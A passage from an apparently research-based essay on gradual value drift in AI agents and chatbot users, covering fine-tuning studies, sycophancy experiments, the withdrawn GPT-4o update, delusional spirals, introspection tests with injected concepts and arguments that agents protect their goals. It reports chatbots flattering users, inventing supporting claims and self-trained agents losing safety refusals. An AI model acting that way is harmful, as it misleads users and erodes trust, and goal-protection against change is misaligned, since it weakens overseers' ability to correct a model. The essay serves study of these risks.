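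An agent may also become less safe because it is becoming less capable in general. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lost skills they had already mastered, whichever part of the agent was being updated. For example, new memories can crowd out useful old ones. An agent that can no longer recognise phishing pages may click on one even if it values security as much as before.

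### Values acquired in training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In *supervised fine-tuning* it learns to imitate example answers, and in *preference optimisation* it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout both stages. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

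Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, a Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became more neutral by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its neutrality was close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed in neutrality (0.01) but became more supportive by 0.15. These shifts matched the positions in the data, as 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

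This is unusually clear evidence that an optimising process determined the direction of a change, because the same model's opinions shifted differently when the researchers repeated the process with a different target. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the shift in opinions was a by-product. It is less certain that the opinions amount to values. A model that has only been trained to predict text has few settled views to lose, and it may have learned a cautious style from WildChat's neutral answers, which GPT-3.5 wrote.

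Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation then changed little, because the two answers in a pair usually differ in style but take much the same position. But some of the shifts they call minimal are not that small. One method, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 0.27. The researchers also built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides. When it favoured supportive answers on immigration, another method, DPO, raised the model's support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, had no effect. When the data opposed the position the model had already learned, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite position.

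Sharply contrasting ratings may also help explain why training on user feedback changed Williams and colleagues' models so quickly.

The last dataset a model was trained on is an unreliable guide to its views, because later training doesn't simply overwrite earlier training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning answers. After the first round of fine-tuning, copies trained on 0, 50 and 100 per cent Democratic-leaning answers scored 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98 for agreement with the Democratic side. After further rounds, copies could end up with the same party preference even when their final mixtures differed greatly.

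Some agents also train on tasks they set themselves. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell in every model they tested after training on self-generated data. They checked two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and the scores declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Training rewarded success at the tasks, not harmful behaviour, so the decline again looks like a side effect. Unlike the lessons saved in memory, this change is in the weights, so deleting a file can't remove it.

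The same change in a model's weights can look severe or only moderate, depending on whether the model reasons before it answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on data with different shares of harmful examples and compared them with a version trained on none. When all the examples were harmful and the model answered immediately, its rate of aligned answers to questions about self-interest was 39.8 percentage points lower than the comparison version's. The gap was 20.4 points when the model could first reason for up to 256 tokens, and 16.9 points with 4,096 tokens. Reasoning also raised the comparison version's rate from 84 to 97 per cent, which left less room for differences to appear.

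## Measured changes in people who use AI

Researchers can't rerun a month of a person's life as they can an agent's task. The best substitute is a randomised trial, which assigns people to chatbots by chance. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbots.

The trials so far have mostly measured beliefs, moods and dependence on the chatbot, all of which can change while a person's values stay the same.

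### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, run by the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. The task took about six minutes on average.

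People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains part of this, since the fastest writers moved furthest towards the assistant's opinion. But opinions also differed in a survey after the task, where 45 per cent of those who had worked with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which researchers usually call a small effect.

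Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Its suggestions were called unbalanced by 10 per cent of those who agreed with it and 30 per cent of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still found the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views and used a strongly biased assistant. They surveyed people only once, so the result doesn't show how long the shift lasted. The shift wasn't gradual, since the assistant's influence was visible in the first sentence people wrote and didn't grow after that.

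Two other experiments tested whether people adopt an AI system's bias in their own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of trials when the system disagreed with them and in 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Their own judgements also became more biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples, first with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample and then without it. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Both experiments used quick judgements with a correct answer, so they are better evidence about learned errors than about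 values.

A warning can also weaken open persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to talk them out of an economic misconception. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other party's sources.

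People may accept an AI system's influence on their writing even when they can see it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about their political opinions with and without AI, and 11,091 others read the results. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions, users accepted the text less often. These results concern how writers appear to others, and a person can publish an exaggerated paragraph without coming to believe it. But a further group of readers found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more, so the exaggeration may still change readers' opinions.

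### Advice from a chatbot that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how readily 11 leading models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

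Two preregistered experiments then tested how such agreement affects people. Preregistering means recording the plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both experiments used scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average score with the sycophantic chatbot minus the average with the other one.

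| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Personality, demographic background and attitudes to AI made little difference. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may be why people were less willing to make amends.

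Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on ratings or return visits would therefore have an incentive to influence users by making them feel they were right.

The experiments compared two chatbots and had no group that thought about the conflict alone. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, or the other may have made them less sure, and probably both happened to some degree. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. A woman who decides she owes her friend no apology may value the friendship as much as ever. If she reached the same conclusion after every argument for a year, she might come to expect less of herself, but nobody in the study had more than one conversation.

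### Four weeks of daily use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 participants talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive use that harms a person's life.

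By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is good evidence that chatbots had an effect, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In the randomised comparisons, people who used an engaging voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, perhaps unexpectedly. The estimated difference from text was 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for the engaging voice and 0.07 for the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. These estimates adjust for how long people talked, which the type of chatbot also affected. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Adjusting for this difference can bias the comparison between the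 randomly assigned groups.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people having a bad month may have talked more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the questions the team registered in advance, which concern voice and topic, not the amount of use.

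Participants' dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after their first week, and the typical participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day. The trial is therefore a weak test of what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

Studies of companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, also give mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session over a week. Loneliness also fell in the control group, probably because the daily check-ins themselves felt caring, but the companion's users were less lonely than the control group on most days. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who already used companions, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social circles, but the survey could not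 show which came first.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Trials control what each participant receives, but the conversations in them may be unlike the ones people have at home. Chat logs record everyday conversations, without that control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

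They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave her job. A chatbot might mislead her about her chances elsewhere. It might lead her to put salary first when she cares more about creative work. Or it might write an application that misrepresents her, which she sends unchanged.

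A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have such an effect. One Claude model screened out purely technical chats, and another rated the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written. The rates below for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

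| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

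The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why its figure for actions is higher than the severe rate. The rates vary greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. At the overall rate for reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

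In most of these conversations, the user had asked for the judgement or advice the chatbot gave. People wanted to know whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to an ex, and they seldom objected to the answer. False beliefs typically grew during a conversation, as the user built on each confirmation. Value judgements usually didn't escalate, because users kept asking for verdicts but didn't leave more of their judgement to the chatbot each time.

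A language model assigned the ratings. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates.

Better ratings wouldn't remove the main limits of the data. The analysis treats every conversation separately, so it can't follow a user from one week to the next. It has no comparison group, and some of the people who ended relationships after talking to Claude would have ended them anyway. Someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. All the data comes from one company's product, whose users and behaviour may differ from those of other chatbots.

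### What users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated positively more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. When there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers, ratings were below average. But users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't think the beliefs were false.

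The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. The researchers can't explain the rise. Users may have become more willing to discuss private matters, or fewer people may have used the rating buttons to complain about simple failures as models improved.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that other changes may have contributed.

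OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update.

Williams and colleagues had produced a similar result with simulated users a few months earlier. The GPT-4o update showed that it can also happen with real users, in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The update is evidence of how training on approval affects a model, but not of lasting changes in users. Many users noticed the flattery at once, and a milder version might have stayed in use for longer.

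Training on human preferences doesn't always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers in place of human judges during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose the best from larger and larger selections. The share of chosen answers that were disempowering barely changed as the selections grew. The preference model therefore neither favoured such answers, as users appeared to, nor penalised them.

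### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

In early 2025 an accountant called Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells his story from press reports and adds that a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of what people call "delusional spirals" or "AI psychosis". We can't tell from these reports how many of those people would have become ill without a chatbot, or how common such cases are.

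It is tempting to think that only careless or vulnerable people could end up like this. Chandra and colleagues tested that idea with a mathematical model of an ideal *Bayesian*, someone who adjusts her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. **She states an opinion.** If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so.
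2. **The chatbot looks at two pieces of news.** Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. **The chatbot reports one of them.** With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports what she has just said, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
4. **She updates her belief.** She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the side it supports.

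She begins 50 per cent sure of the false view, and to become 99 per cent sure she has to hear at least 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of π and counted how many reached that point. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The rate was significantly higher even when π was only 0.1, and it rose to one half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to her opinion, misled her less often. False information therefore isn't the only cause, because the sycophantic chatbot also adapts to her opinion and its replies then influence what she believes.

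This user's one important false belief is that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers therefore tried two remedies, one applied to the chatbot and the other to the user.

The first was to restrict the chatbot to true news, while still letting it choose which item to mention. This reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, and the paper's settings show why. Each of the two items has a 40 per cent chance of supporting the false view that vaccines are dangerous. If the chatbot always chooses the more agreeable item, then when she says vaccines are dangerous, she hears support for that view 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), because only one item has to support it. When she says they are safe, she hears that they are dangerous only if both items support that view, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4²). While she is undecided, these average out at 40 per cent, the same as with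 an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false view, over half of what she hears supports it, and the conversation tends to make her surer. An early run of three misleading reports is enough to take her past that point.

The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she estimated how sycophantic it was while she learned about vaccines. She spiralled much less often, and if the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she soon noticed and discounted what it reported. At lower levels of sycophancy, with π from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the remedies didn't eliminate spirals either. A chatbot that only selected true facts misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

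The informed user's risk must be small, though. She understands everything about the chatbot except how sycophantic it is, so her confidence is justified on average. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought equally likely, she can become 99 per cent sure of something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred. The title's claim about ideal Bayesians is therefore most striking for the user who wrongly trusts the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, since one in a thousand of a billion users is a million people.

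The user in the model also never talks to a doctor, reads a newspaper or gets bored, and each of these would probably protect a real person. Real people also have weaknesses that she lacks. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. The model shows that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral in principle, but it doesn't show that sycophancy caused theirs.

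### Values over months

The simulated user changes her mind about a fact rather than about what matters to her. There is very little evidence about changes in people's values. The trials asked people about opinions, intentions, loneliness and dependence, and the longest lasted four weeks. Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring values, since one of their categories concerns value judgements, but they define it by comparing a person's judgements with values she already holds. Someone who has gradually come to care about status more than creative work will make judgements that fit her new values, so a transcript from that stage would contain nothing to flag. We therefore can't infer anything about slow change from their finding of no confirmed cases in 1.5 million conversations.

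Researchers could test directly whether chatbots change people's values by asking people what matters to them, randomly assigning them to different chatbots for six months or a year, and then asking again. A group without a chatbot would show how much people change anyway, and questioning everyone again some months later would show whether any effect had lasted.

If the chatbots differed only in what their training had rewarded, the trial could also help distinguish takeover from other kinds of drift. It could do this only on average across large groups, not for any one person.

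## Why the host does not notice

Few people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' biased assistant noticed the bias, although they had just read its suggestions. A host whose values change over months has an even harder time noticing. It usually compares itself with its recent past, and it judges the difference by values that may already have changed. Memory doesn't reliably reveal the change either, because people can defend opinions they never held. A dated record would help a host that has forgotten its original values, but not one that now thinks they were foolish.

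### A reference that moves with the host

Suppose a woman reviews her opinions every Sunday and objects to any shift of more than 2 points on a 100-point scale since the previous review. If her opinions move 1 point a week in the same direction, she never objects, and after 50 weeks they have moved 50 points. If she instead compared her opinions with a record made at the start, she would find a shift of 3 points in the third week and object.

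Remembering further back helps only up to a point. Suppose she compares her current opinions with a general sense of what she has always thought, and each week this sense closes half the gap between the two. She finds a gap of 1 point in the first week, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it never exceeds 2. If her sense of the past closes only a quarter of the gap each week, the gap reaches 2.3 points in the third week and she objects. But she would again miss a process that moved her half as fast, because the gap levels off at the weekly shift divided by the fraction of the gap closed each week.

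The host could object to smaller shifts, but her opinions also vary with mood and the week's news, so she would soon be objecting to ordinary variation. Statistical monitors that use a moving reference have the same weakness.

As an AI agent works, its context fills up with a record of its own actions. If agents tend to copy those actions, as Arike and colleagues' experiments suggest, each departure from the goal makes the next one look more normal.

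### Standards that follow recent experience

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can hold a standard steady while the things they judge change. In the first of seven studies, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of the other students, who saw a steady mix, hardly changed.

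The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral ones as threats. In another study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and they then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

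The effect persisted even when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and even when they instructed and paid students to be consistent.

In a gradual takeover, the things a host used to object to usually become more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more frequent, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If moral standards work the same way, a person who meets a little more dishonesty every month will count less and less of it as dishonest. But the researchers tested rising frequency only with dots, and in their ethics study they only made unethical proposals less frequent.

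The effect also appeared when blue dots became rare abruptly. The studies are therefore good evidence that people's standards follow recent experience, but they don't show that slow changes are harder to notice than fast ones.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with a well-established finding from visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) cite later work that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. They also trained a simple neural network on two categories whose proportions changed partway through. It erred in the opposite direction from Levari's student participants, recognising only 61 per cent of the items in the category that had become rare. The network is far too small to tell us much about language models.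 FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* lists the original paper as a candidate for independent replication, and a researcher there is looking for collaborators.

### Slow changes in plain sight

People often miss a large change in a picture if it coincides with a blink or a flash. This *change blindness* also occurs when the change is slow and nothing hides it. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* points out that comparing the picture before and after should reveal the change even to someone who didn't see it happen. Researchers disagree about why this comparison fails. Early accounts held that the brain stores very little of what a person saw a moment ago, while others suggest that viewers never paid attention to the detail before it changed.

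If changes in values worked similarly, the two explanations would call for different remedies. Someone who can't remember her old opinion needs a written record, but someone who remembers it and never thinks about it may only need a friend to ask her about it.

A third possibility is that other events distract people. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* used 11 videos, each with one slow change and one to three quick ones. Viewers were no worse at spotting the slow change in videos with more quick changes, though 11 videos are too few to rule out a modest effect.

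### When the judge has changed

A host could keep a perfect record of its old values and still see nothing wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The host judges a change by the values it holds when it looks.
2. By then, the change has already altered those values.
3. The altered values approve of the change, or at least don't object to it.

If all three are true, the host will not object, however large the change.

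The first premise is false if the host judges a change before it happens, or if the host has committed in advance to follow its earlier judgement.

Often only some of a host's values have changed, and the host can still use the others to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a year of conversations with a chatbot has made a man contemptuous of people who vote differently, but he cares about honesty as much as he ever did. One evening he catches himself repeating a story about them that he knows is false, and it bothers him. He may not see anything wrong with his contempt, but he can notice that it has led him to lie.

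The third premise fails when the new values give the host reason to object to their source. For example, a chatbot that slowly makes its user suspicious of technology companies may also make her suspicious of the chatbot.

The argument is therefore weakest early on, when most of the host's values are intact, but there is also little to object to at that stage. As a rough illustration, suppose the strength of the host's objection is the size of the shift multiplied by the share of its original values that remain. After a shift of 10 points out of 100, the objection is 10 × 0.9, or 9. It rises to 25 at 50 points and falls back to 9 at 90 points. A host that would act only on an objection of 30 would never act, even with an accurate record. One that would act at 20 has to read its record before its values have shifted much more than 70 points. Real values don't follow such a neat formula, but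 a host probably gets more use out of an old record if it reads it early.

### Defending answers they never gave

A person can compare her present opinion with her past one only if she knows what the past one was. *Choice-blindness* experiments test this by secretly changing people's answers. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which people filled in a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, and the researchers used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When asked to explain their views, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

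During a close Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on issues that divided the two political blocs (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants again missed altered answers, but unlike in Sweden, their voting intentions didn't change. They were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. So some trace of the original opinion seems to survive, and a drop in confidence might be a useful sign for an observer. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's own survey answers could make them see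 themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

Missing a swapped answer doesn't prove that a person has changed her mind. Some participants may have had no settled opinion, and others may have been too polite to contradict a researcher. The swaps were also sudden and left a false answer to spot, whereas a gradual takeover changes the opinion itself. The experiments are better evidence that people can give sincere-sounding reasons for a view they didn't reach by those reasons. A host that can explain why its values changed may likewise be giving reasons that didn't cause the change.

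If a process that influences a host can also edit the host's record, the host may accept the edited version and defend it.

Choosing something may also change how much a person likes it. In a typical experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that much of this shift can be an artefact, because ratings are imprecise and the choice partly reveals a preference that the first rating missed. Three studies found an apparent change even when people chose only after both ratings. The review concludes that a real effect remains after correcting for this, but is considerably smaller than earlier work suggested. If the effect extends to values, a host that lets a small step pass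 may come to like the result slightly more.

### Can a language model detect changes to itself?

When a language model is asked whether something has changed it, its answer may be entirely made up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) checks such answers by making the changes deliberately. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those of a control prompt, which left a pattern that roughly represents capitals or shouting. Adding this pattern to the model's activations while it does something else is called *concept injection*.

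Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, did best. They detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the right strength and in the right part of the network. Opus 4.1 once reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

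*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured both hits and false alarms for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model:

| Version of the model | Detects an injection | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Trained as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version does no better than chance. The assistant never raises a false alarm but misses about nine injections in ten. The researchers made the third version by removing a pattern in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. They suspect that training models to refuse also trains them to deny having thoughts or internal states. In another test, a small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts the researchers had not used to train it, without adding false alarms.

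Even the better detection rate would be of limited use if tampering were rare. If someone had tampered with one session in a thousand, the third version would raise about 114 false alarms for every true one.

Other models give similar results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Both detected many injections but often named the wrong concept. There were no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, although so few trials can't exclude a false-alarm rate of several per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about earlier injections. It correctly named "programming" 99.7 per cent of the time and "truth" 95.6 per cent, but hardly ever recognised "cats" or "bread". It also answered "programming" in 43 per cent of cases where a different concept had been injected, so the 99.7 per cent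 figure overstates how well it recognised that concept.

These tests are easier than noticing a gradual takeover because the injections are sudden and the question usually tells the model what to look for. When the Gemma researchers asked the model only whether it noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. They also describe detection as recognising that an internal state doesn't fit the rest of the context. Retraining would probably leave no such mismatch, because the altered state would be the model's normal one.

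In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's answers, where it made no sense, and the model then called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently been checking the word against its earlier internal state, so altering that state removed the mismatch.

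Lindsey also cites earlier work in which models could describe tendencies they had learned in training. This gives them an advantage over a person who can't see her own habits, but a model can describe a tendency without knowing that it is new. It has no automatic access to its previous version, so someone has to show it a record. The ability to detect injections also comes from training. In a model called OLMo, it first appeared after preference optimisation, so later training might weaken it.

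### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their *utility functions*, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. It would then work against everything it had wanted, so it has a reason to prevent the change beforehand. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might gain by adopting a taste for revenge if its rivals can see that it has done so. If he is right, a capable AI agent should be very hard to take over.

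*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that one kind of idealised agent will not choose to change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and uses its current utility function to judge the future. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it give itself a new utility function that is always at its maximum. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then would use the bug, while one that still judges by chess would leave it alone, because it would foresee that it would stop trying to win.

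*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) questions whether rationality requires even this. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it stops acting on it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first unless she presses a button to keep it. The critic says she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because keeping the goal is necessary for finishing the wall. Elsewhere in the discussion, a co-author of the paper discusses a woman who gives up her goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. The co-author says an agent can foresee a goal's failure and consider it irrelevant, because the agent will no longer have the goal by then.

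The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a goal. Marian has a reason to press the button if she wants the wall to be blue, but not if she only wants to succeed at whatever she is trying to do at the time. Many human goals seem to be like the first. For example, a parent who wants her children to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them.

Gradual takeover is a problem even for an agent that wants to keep its goals. Marian knows what will happen if she doesn't press the button, but a coding agent that tidies a sentence in its instruction file probably doesn't foresee that two hundred such edits will reverse its priorities. Omohundro warns that a modification could subtly change an agent's goals, and he expects agents to study themselves closely before making one. The injection experiments suggest that language models are still poor at studying themselves.

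To protect its goals, the host would have to foresee the whole sequence of shifts and judge it by the values it held at the start. Foreseeing only the next step isn't enough. Suppose the harm of a shift is the square of its size, so that a shift of 1 point does 1 unit of harm and a shift of 50 points does 2,500, and suppose resisting a step does 5 units of harm. If the host judges each weekly 1-point step by the values it holds that week, it compares a harm of 1 with a harm of 5 and lets the step pass. After 50 weeks, the total harm by its original values is 2,500, while resisting every step would have done only 250.

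Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a related result for agents that make small mistakes. Their agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and it values a reward γ times as much for every step it has to wait. Its choices can fall short of the best one by up to ε, measured from the moment it chooses. After t steps of possible self-modification, the future value it loses can be as large as

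min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at the fiftieth. From the sixty-seventh step onwards it is 10, everything the agent could have earned. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 1 fifty steps ahead counts as only about 0.005 today, so an agent that can make mistakes of 0.01 may accept it.

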